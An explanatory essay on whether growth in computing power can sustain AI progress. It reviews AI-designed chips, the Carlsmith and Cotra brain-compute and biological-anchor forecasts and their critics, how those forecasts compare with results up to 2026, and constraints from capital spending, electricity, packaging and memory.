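AI has also helped design the chips it runs on, which could in principle speed up hardware as well as methods. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Google has used the program, now named AlphaChip, in several generations of its TPU. For Trillium, one of those generations, Google reported that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks and made their wiring an average of 6.2 percent shorter than in layouts by the company's engineers.

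Other researchers doubted that the program was better than existing tools. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of it in 2023 and found that an older search method and commercial software generally did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the program's training on earlier chips and had given it too little compute. Google's continued use of the program suggests that it is useful, but doesn't show how much it improves on good conventional software.

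AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that test best. It found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. It also sped up an important step in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, it rises 1 percent about every nine days.

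So far these are useful savings on particular parts of the work. Faster design would lower the cost of making specialised chips, which Hooker saw as a barrier to new methods, but it would not make wafers cheaper or fabs quicker to build.

### What would happen to methods if hardware growth slowed

AI forecasts often add a steady rate of algorithmic progress to the projected growth in compute. If better methods really halved the compute required every eight months regardless of scale, slower hardware growth would put at risk the progress that comes from chips and budgets, which has recently been more than half of the total, but progress from methods would continue.

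Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a worse outcome. Their figure of 63 percent a year, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, implies that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to compute^0.35. When compute grows fivefold a year, as it recently has for the largest language models, the advantage grows by about 75 percent a year. If budgets stopped rising and compute grew only as fast as price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, the advantage would grow by only 15 percent a year. Measured algorithmic progress would then slow sharply even if researchers remained as inventive.

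*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better method adds nothing until there is enough training compute to use it. Automated researchers might then greatly improve methods, but models would not improve much until developers had the hardware. Real methods are less extreme, since some of the savings Gundlach and colleagues measured were the same at every size they tested.

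Automating research may also make it more dependent on hardware. A human researcher needs computers only for experiments, while an AI researcher also runs on them. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments. It could take chips from customers or from its largest training runs, but it can reassign those chips only once.

Slower growth would still leave developers with far more compute than they had when they found the transformer. They could keep making models cheaper to run and look for methods that work at the scale they already have. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic within a year, though the company removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about fourfold a year when METR studied it, so the findings are little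 evidence of how fast research would go if that growth stopped.

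## 2020 to 2026: forecasts of human-level AI from computing power, and how they look now

In 2020 two researchers at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy returned to Moravec's idea of comparing computers with the brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computation it would take to do what the brain does. Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when somebody could afford to train a machine of that power, whereas Moravec had asked when people could afford to run one. Training takes far more computation. One image network that Carlsmith mentions needed a billion times as many operations to train as to label a single picture.

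### How much computation the brain's work takes

Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts and asked how many operations per second would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge. A builder can count the bricks in an existing bridge to find a number that is enough, but can't learn from that count the smallest number that would work.

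Carlsmith relied most on counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. He thought an average neuron fires from once every ten seconds to once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses each second. (In 1998, Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second per neuron.) If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith also allowed 100 to a million operations a second per neuron for working out whether it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He guessed that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

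He also estimated the whole brain by scaling up from parts that computers can partly imitate. Moravec's figure for the retina gives a fairly low estimate, but newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals use at least 10,000 times as many operations, which gives a much higher one.

Another method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can do in a second. Carlsmith found this limit persuasive but not airtight. He only briefly discussed another approach, based on how much information different parts of the brain send each other.

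| Method | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's estimate for the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gave a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. In 2020, about ten graphics processors costing $10,000 each could together reach 10¹⁵ at peak speed.

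The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in a normally behaving animal. One group trained an artificial network to imitate a single neuron from the cortex, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ operations a second. But a pocket calculator can add numbers without imitating how a person adds them, and a much simpler program might likewise do the same useful work as the brain.

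### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's draft report estimates when a project could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, copies of such a model would together have to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using six weighted comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

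| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
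| What all animals have computed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain does by age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does 10²⁴ in that time. That is only a few times the computation used to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near transformative, and engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Cotra therefore raised the figure by a factor of 10,000 and still gave it little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

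Cotra gave most of the weight to the three brain-sized networks. They differ in what she called the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run research projects. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that technical reviewers disputed this part the most. A model can write a long essay by adding one good sentence at a time, so it may never have to train on whole essays. If scientific research also breaks down into short steps, the anchors that require less computing power apply.

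For the anchor with the largest weight, Cotra assumed that the network would do about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, because artificial networks may be less efficient. Training with a total of 3 × 10³⁴ operations would then give the network 3 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 100 billion years, of experience. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $300 quadrillion that year.

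Three trends then bring this cost within a company's budget. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better methods to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The table uses a halving time of 2.5 years for methods, a training budget of $1 billion in 2025, and a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3 percent a year.

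| Year | Operations per dollar | Operations needed | Cost | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10³³ | $19 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10³² | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10³² | $4.6 trillion | $181 billion |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | $290 billion | $440 billion |

The budget overtakes the cost in about 2044. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly repeats the assumption that Moore's law will continue. For this anchor, the date would be about 2066 if hardware prices had stayed at their 2020 level, but cheaper hardware supplies less than a third of the yearly progress while spending is still growing.

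The choice of anchor affects the forecast date less than the table of anchors suggests. The longest tasks need 100,000 times as much computation as the shortest, which is about 17 doublings. The three trends together provide 1.3 doublings a year, so the forecast for the longest tasks is only 13 years later than for the shortest, or 21 years later once spending reaches its limit.

Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated about an 8 percent chance that the training would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Her median was 2050.

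In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036, mainly because she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now required only that it automate most of the work of AI research, since this would speed up the development of everything else. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. In the worked example, that correction alone brings the date forward by about three years.

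### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and they can't work out a date from it without knowing the other two.

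He thought the amount of computation the brain does was almost useless for estimating how much a machine would need. He compared such estimates to predicting that the first generally intelligent computer will run on 20 watts because the brain does. He also expected the estimates to be too high. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they have, so later methods will need less than the best method of 2020, probably by working in a way nobody can yet describe.

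Cotra's model assumes that better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past and calculated that methods would have become about 50 times as efficient in the 15 years to 2021. If so, researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computing power as that system used. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

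He also complained that forecasters always seem to put strong AI thirty years away, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median was exactly thirty years after her report, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show an error in her calculation. Her revised median of 2040 was only 18 years away at the time.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that if people can eventually afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, cheaper methods can only bring the date forward. This defence works if brute-force training would succeed at all, but it gives up much of the precision that made a median of 2050 interesting. Yudkowsky's argument is also imprecise, since it gives good reasons to expect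 AI earlier than Cotra did but no way to calculate how much earlier.

### A forecast of less than 1 percent

Open Philanthropy later held an essay contest on the same question. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), came to a very different conclusion. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who had studied semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. To meet their definition, AI had to be able to do nearly all valuable work for at most $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot bodies. They listed ten events that had to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

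| Requirement | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
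| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| A depression does not prevent it | 95% |

The chances multiply to 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any calculation with ten factors will tend to give a low answer.

The running cost is the hardest requirement to meet, and it depends on their estimate of the brain's computing power. They argued that a real neuron is about 1,000 times as complex as Cotra had assumed, and that it computes about 100 times a second, because not firing also depends on computation. This raises her estimate from 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ operations a second to 10²⁰–10²¹, near the top of Carlsmith's range. An Nvidia H100 did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour to rent, so a machine equal to the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The price had to fall 100,000-fold.

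They expected hardware to supply very little of this. Operations per dollar had been rising by about 27 percent a year, or roughly 38-fold in 15 years, and they left the other five years for building the machines. Even that rate looked hard to sustain. Between Nvidia's A100 and H100 systems, about three years apart, transistors per dollar fell slightly. The gain in speed came in roughly equal parts from denser chips, faster clocks and better design, and they expected improvements in density and clock speed to slow down.

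The cost of electricity was another obstacle. A million H100s, enough for 10²¹ operations a second, would use about $100,000 worth of electricity an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw less than a 1 percent chance that cheap fusion power or better transistors would solve this. They were 99 percent sure that if cheap human-level AI arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than the brain.

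Their doubts about algorithms came from the history of the field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. They also thought learning from experience would be slow, since an AI chef that improves its recipe after each soufflé can't bake a hundred soufflés any faster than a person can.

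### The forecasts against the record

The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that AI price-performance has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, the same rate Cotra assumed, even though transistors almost stopped getting cheaper. At that rate, it would improve 64-fold in 15 years, compared with the 38-fold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast. If the faster growth since 2023 lasted, the improvement would be about 400-fold, still far below the 100,000-fold they thought necessary.

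Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast methods would improve. The blogger Scott Alexander revisited her model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on John Crox's review of the model's 2023 successor. Cotra had in effect expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that amounts to 1.5 million-fold growth instead of 2,200-fold. Methods improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which explains about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Correcting the figures moves the successor model's forecast from 2043 to 2030.

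Cotra had based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, then slowed it. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With his test against the past, Yudkowsky had therefore identified the assumption that mattered most. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also support him, since they suggest that the switch to the transformer alone saved far more computation at large scale than Cotra's rate implies for several years of progress. But their results also make the threefold figure uncertain, because some of that gain appears only when developers use more compute.

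Alexander gives Yudkowsky less credit for expecting a new approach to make Cotra's measurements useless. Companies improved their models mostly by enlarging the kind of network she had considered, and later by having it do more computation before answering.

The training compute reached so far allows a rough check of the anchors themselves. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If methods had improved threefold a year for five years, matching it with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ operations. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and Grok 4 did not transform the world, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. If the 2020-equivalent figure grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach about 4 × 10³⁰ by December 2026, still one twenty-fifth of what the next anchor requires. These numbers neither confirm nor refute the most heavily weighted anchors.

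Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast has fared worst on the cost of running models. A language model with 100 billion parameters that writes 100 tokens a second does about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, five million times fewer than their lower estimate for the brain. At their price for an H100, the arithmetic costs five cents an hour. Real costs are much higher, because chips are idle while data loads from memory, some models are larger, and a hard task can occupy many copies at once. Even a hundred times as much would be $5 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the route most likely to succeed was to use much less computation than the brain, but they gave it a chance of at most 20 percent. For work that models can already do, this route has largely succeeded.

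This does not make the whole forecast wrong. Even if the first three requirements in its table were certain, the other seven would leave only about a 10 percent chance by 2043. Generating text cheaply also doesn't show that AI can do physical tasks such as cooking. Models now train in parallel on mathematics and programming, but that is little evidence of how well they would learn jobs where feedback comes slowly from people or the physical world.

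The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. METR measures it by how long a skilled person needs for a software task that the model completes half the time. Alexander wrote in 2026 that this length was about to reach a day, and by December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits its claim to software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. A model that succeeds half the time is also too unreliable for a project that needs several such tasks in a row, unless someone corrects its mistakes.

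Alexander thinks these results rule out Cotra's shortest tasks, since models can do work that takes people seconds and are still not transformative. But METR measures how long a person takes to finish a task, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for each lesson in training. Models trained mainly to predict the next token can now work on a problem for hours, which seems to support the reviewers who thought long tasks would not need long training examples.

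The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same rapid progress across many tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. These scores were above the earlier trend of 14 points a year. The index compares models with one another, so no score marks human level.

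In mathematics, models have produced results that no person had. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This was the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. An Anthropic model found the core of a separate refutation without human help. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the first week of December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. That week, GeekRadar also reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

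These results are much stronger evidence of general ability than chess programs' wins over the best players, even though mathematics and chess both have exact rules. The models had to find new ideas in several fields and could not simply search a fixed set of moves. However, a computer can check a finished proof, an advantage that most work lacks.

### Which definitions of human-level AI has met

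| Definition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: does many things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, since 2023 or earlier |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: has the full mental range of a well-educated adult | Not by GPT-5, which scored 57% in 2025 |
| Cotra, 2022: automates most of the work of AI research | Partly |
| Müller and Bostrom: does most professions as well as a typical person | No |
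| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour | No |
| Grace and colleagues: does every task better and more cheaply than people | No |
| Cotra, 2020: changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | Not yet |

Cotra's lower bar is closer to being met than the others that remain. Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. But people supervised that work, and the models Epoch AI tested could not invent a good training method by themselves.

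The three definitions that cover ordinary jobs have not been met, because those jobs include physical work such as nursing, building and cooking, and none of the results in software or mathematics involve a robot. A definition restricted to office work would be easier to meet, but even in software, one of the fields where AI is strongest, people at Google DeepMind still had to guide or contribute to most code changes in October 2026.

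Many forecasters expected AI to reach ordinary human ability first and exceed the best experts later. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to being clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. But before AI could do most office jobs, it solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best experts for decades.

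## 2023 to 2026: whether money, electricity and chips can keep computing growing

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. If they stopped raising their budgets, better hardware would be the only source of growth left, and the next thousandfold increase would take much longer:

time for a 1,000-fold increase = ln(1,000) / ln(yearly growth)

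| What keeps growing | Growth of training compute per year | Time for 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and length of runs | 5-fold | 4.3 years |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.6-fold | 5.4 years |
| Price-performance, at its rate since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 17 years |
| Price-performance, at its rate since the early 2010s | 1.32-fold | 25 years |

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. At the present rate of growth, developers would reach 5 × 10²⁹, a thousand times as many, in late 2029. If growth came only from hardware improvements, they would reach that number in 2042 or 2050.

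The slowdown would be gradual, because a company with a flat budget still adds new chips to those it owns. Suppose the computing power a company buys each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and its spending then levels off while price-performance keeps rising 1.49-fold a year. If the company keeps its old chips running, its total computing power grows 1.9-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.7-fold in the second, and the growth rate then falls gradually toward 1.49-fold.

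### Capital spending and borrowing

A few cloud companies pay for most of the growth. Fitzgerald found in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

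The four companies' spending cannot keep growing by 84 percent a year for long. At that rate, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year.

Analysts expect much slower growth. The research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence forecast in December that the same four companies and Oracle would spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If Oracle spends about $50 billion in 2026, the five start from roughly $780 billion and would reach that total by increasing their spending 20 percent a year. With price-performance rising 1.49-fold a year, the computing power they buy would grow 1.8-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 12 years.

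Even this slower growth requires outside money. Analysts now expect the five companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028. After the autumn results, they raised their forecasts of capital spending for those years by $189 billion, but their forecasts of operating cash by only $102 billion. S&P says this boom differs from the internet bubble because companies are paying with their own cash instead of debt, but by its own figures that difference is shrinking. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, had already concluded in 2026 that data centre investment was too large for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone (IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

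People in the business disagree about whether money is the tightest limit. The Information called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. The two views are compatible, because a developer can use a richer company's money. Amazon owns the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, so Amazon carries much of the risk that the investment will not pay off.

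### Data centres and the second law

The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, more than the $28 billion estimated for a 2 nm fab, and the cost of the largest data centres is rising far faster than the cost of fabs. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If each gigawatt costs the same to build and equip, the cost of the largest site also doubles every ten months.

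| | Time for the cost to double |
|---|---|
| Leading fab, by Moore's second law | 4 years |
| Leading fab, 1995 to 2025 | 7 years |
| Largest AI data centre, at a constant cost per gigawatt | 10 months |
| Largest training runs, at 3.5-fold a year | 7 months |

The cost per gigawatt may also be rising. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports. That is about $22 billion per gigawatt. New Carlisle, with 1.1 gigawatts, cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate the projected machine would cost about $290 billion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost as high as $50 billion per gigawatt.

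Chipmakers could bear the rising cost of fabs described by Moore's second law because each more expensive fab made cheaper transistors. Doubling the spending on a data centre, however, mostly buys twice as many chips, and each operation costs about as much as before. The owner therefore needs roughly twice the revenue to recover the cost.

New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Spread over five years, $35 billion is $7 billion a year, or $1.14 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. If the equipment is worth using for only three years, the cost is $1.90 an hour. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for data centres, adds about 14 cents an hour.

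A chip's useful life depends on competition from newer chips. With 1.49-fold improvement a year, a dollar buys 3.3 times as many operations after three years, which lowers what customers will pay for older chips. But old chips keep their value when computing is scarce. For example, Anthropic was using xAI's Colossus 1 in 2026, about two years after it opened.

### Electricity and grid connections

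Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be an average of 114 gigawatts. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA expects the sector's carbon dioxide emissions to grow a little more slowly than its electricity use.

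Electricity use by data centres built for AI rose 50 percent in 2025. In its earlier 2026 report, the IEA expected it to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of 25 percent a year. If AI supercomputers keep getting 1.34 times as efficient each year, the computing power in use would grow 1.7-fold a year, or 13-fold in five years. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would multiply it more than a hundredfold if sustained for five years. The IEA's projection therefore implies a sharp slowdown, to a rate close to the 1.8-fold a year implied by S&P's spending forecast.

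Companies have announced far more projects than the IEA expects them to finish. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts in total, about as much as Britain uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times.

Electricity is fairly cheap compared with the chips that use it. An H100 processor costs about $30,000 and, with its supporting equipment, draws up to 1,700 watts. Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas power plants, even with carbon capture, would add only about 20 percent to a developer's hardware bill. By 2030 the figure would be about 40 percent, because the hardware price of each operation is falling faster than the power it needs.

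Delays are a bigger problem than price. Developers can build the largest data centres in under two years, but in the United States a new power plant has recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, a transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists all three among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, memory and chip packaging. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects.

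Some American developers avoid the queue by generating power on site from gas. The IEA calculates that they have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre needs, because a computing load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second and generators need maintenance. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, which created a queue for turbines as well. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas projects to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

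### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI processor needs advanced silicon, stacks of fast memory and a package that joins them. A shortage of any one of these limits production.

Silicon was the least scarce of the three in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100s expected that year would use about 5 percent of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. Packaging was more limited. In December 2023, TSMC could package chips from only about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, the process Nvidia uses for its AI processors. TSMC planned to more than double this capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60 percent a year through 2026. If it kept to that plan, it can now handle nearly 90,000 wafers a month.

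Memory has become the more persistent shortage. Manufacturers raised output of the fast memory used in AI chips partly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, and they have a limited number of those lines. The IEA reported that a shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Wafers have also become scarcer since 2024, as the foundries' recent price increases show, but AI companies could still outbid phone makers for them. Epoch AI estimated that if TSMC used all its most advanced capacity for AI chips, they could supply about ten times as much computing power as in Epoch AI's main projection. Growth at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year would use up that margin in two and a half years, and further growth would then depend on new fabs. TSMC had been adding only 8 percent to its wafer capacity each year, and Epoch AI thought this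 could rise to 27 percent if TSMC raised its investment by half every year.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing, but more slowly than before. It has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

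Leading developers could also take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of it in 2025 (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). In January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). At a third of their peak speed, these chips could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest known training run, more than 200 times in 8.6 months. Training runs can therefore grow faster than chip production for several years, if developers are willing to divert chips from customers and experiments.

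### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked in 2024 whether developers could keep making training runs four times larger each year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required. For each of several resources that might run short, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run that share would allow.

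| Obstacle | Largest training run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to halve the energy per operation, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by these three factors gives a power requirement about 200 times that of Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI guessed that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030 and that the best-supplied company could use 26 percent of it, or 8 gigawatts,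 for a single run.

Data looked less restrictive, because the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens and the indexed web has around 500 trillion. A developer who used 30 times as much text would also make the model about 30 times as large, so the training run could use 900 times as much computing. Images, video and text written by other models could allow even larger runs. The last obstacle is that a network's layers have to work one after another, and each update to the weights depends on the one before. Past a certain point, extra chips cannot make that sequence faster, much as in Amdahl's law.

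Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible and that power would run short first. Two years later, most of its assumptions look about right or slightly cautious.

| Assumption in 2024 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips do 1.28 times as much per watt each year | 1.34 times for leading AI supercomputers |
| Price-performance doubles every 2 years | Every 21 months since 2023 |
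| Production of AI chips grows 30 to 100% a year | About 77%, if each chip gets 1.41 times as fast a year |
| Training runs get 20% longer each year | 40% |
| The largest sites have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | 1.1 gigawatts at New Carlisle, with the record doubling every 10 months |

Epoch AI also calculated that a run of this size would require a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents, with one developer holding a fifth of them. The supply was 15 million in January 2026 and would pass 100 million in early 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

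The evidence on training runs is mixed. If the computing used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023, it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. It would reach about 3.6 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows of a run that large. This may not mean that developers have hit a limit, because they now publish less about their models and put more computing into experiments and inference.

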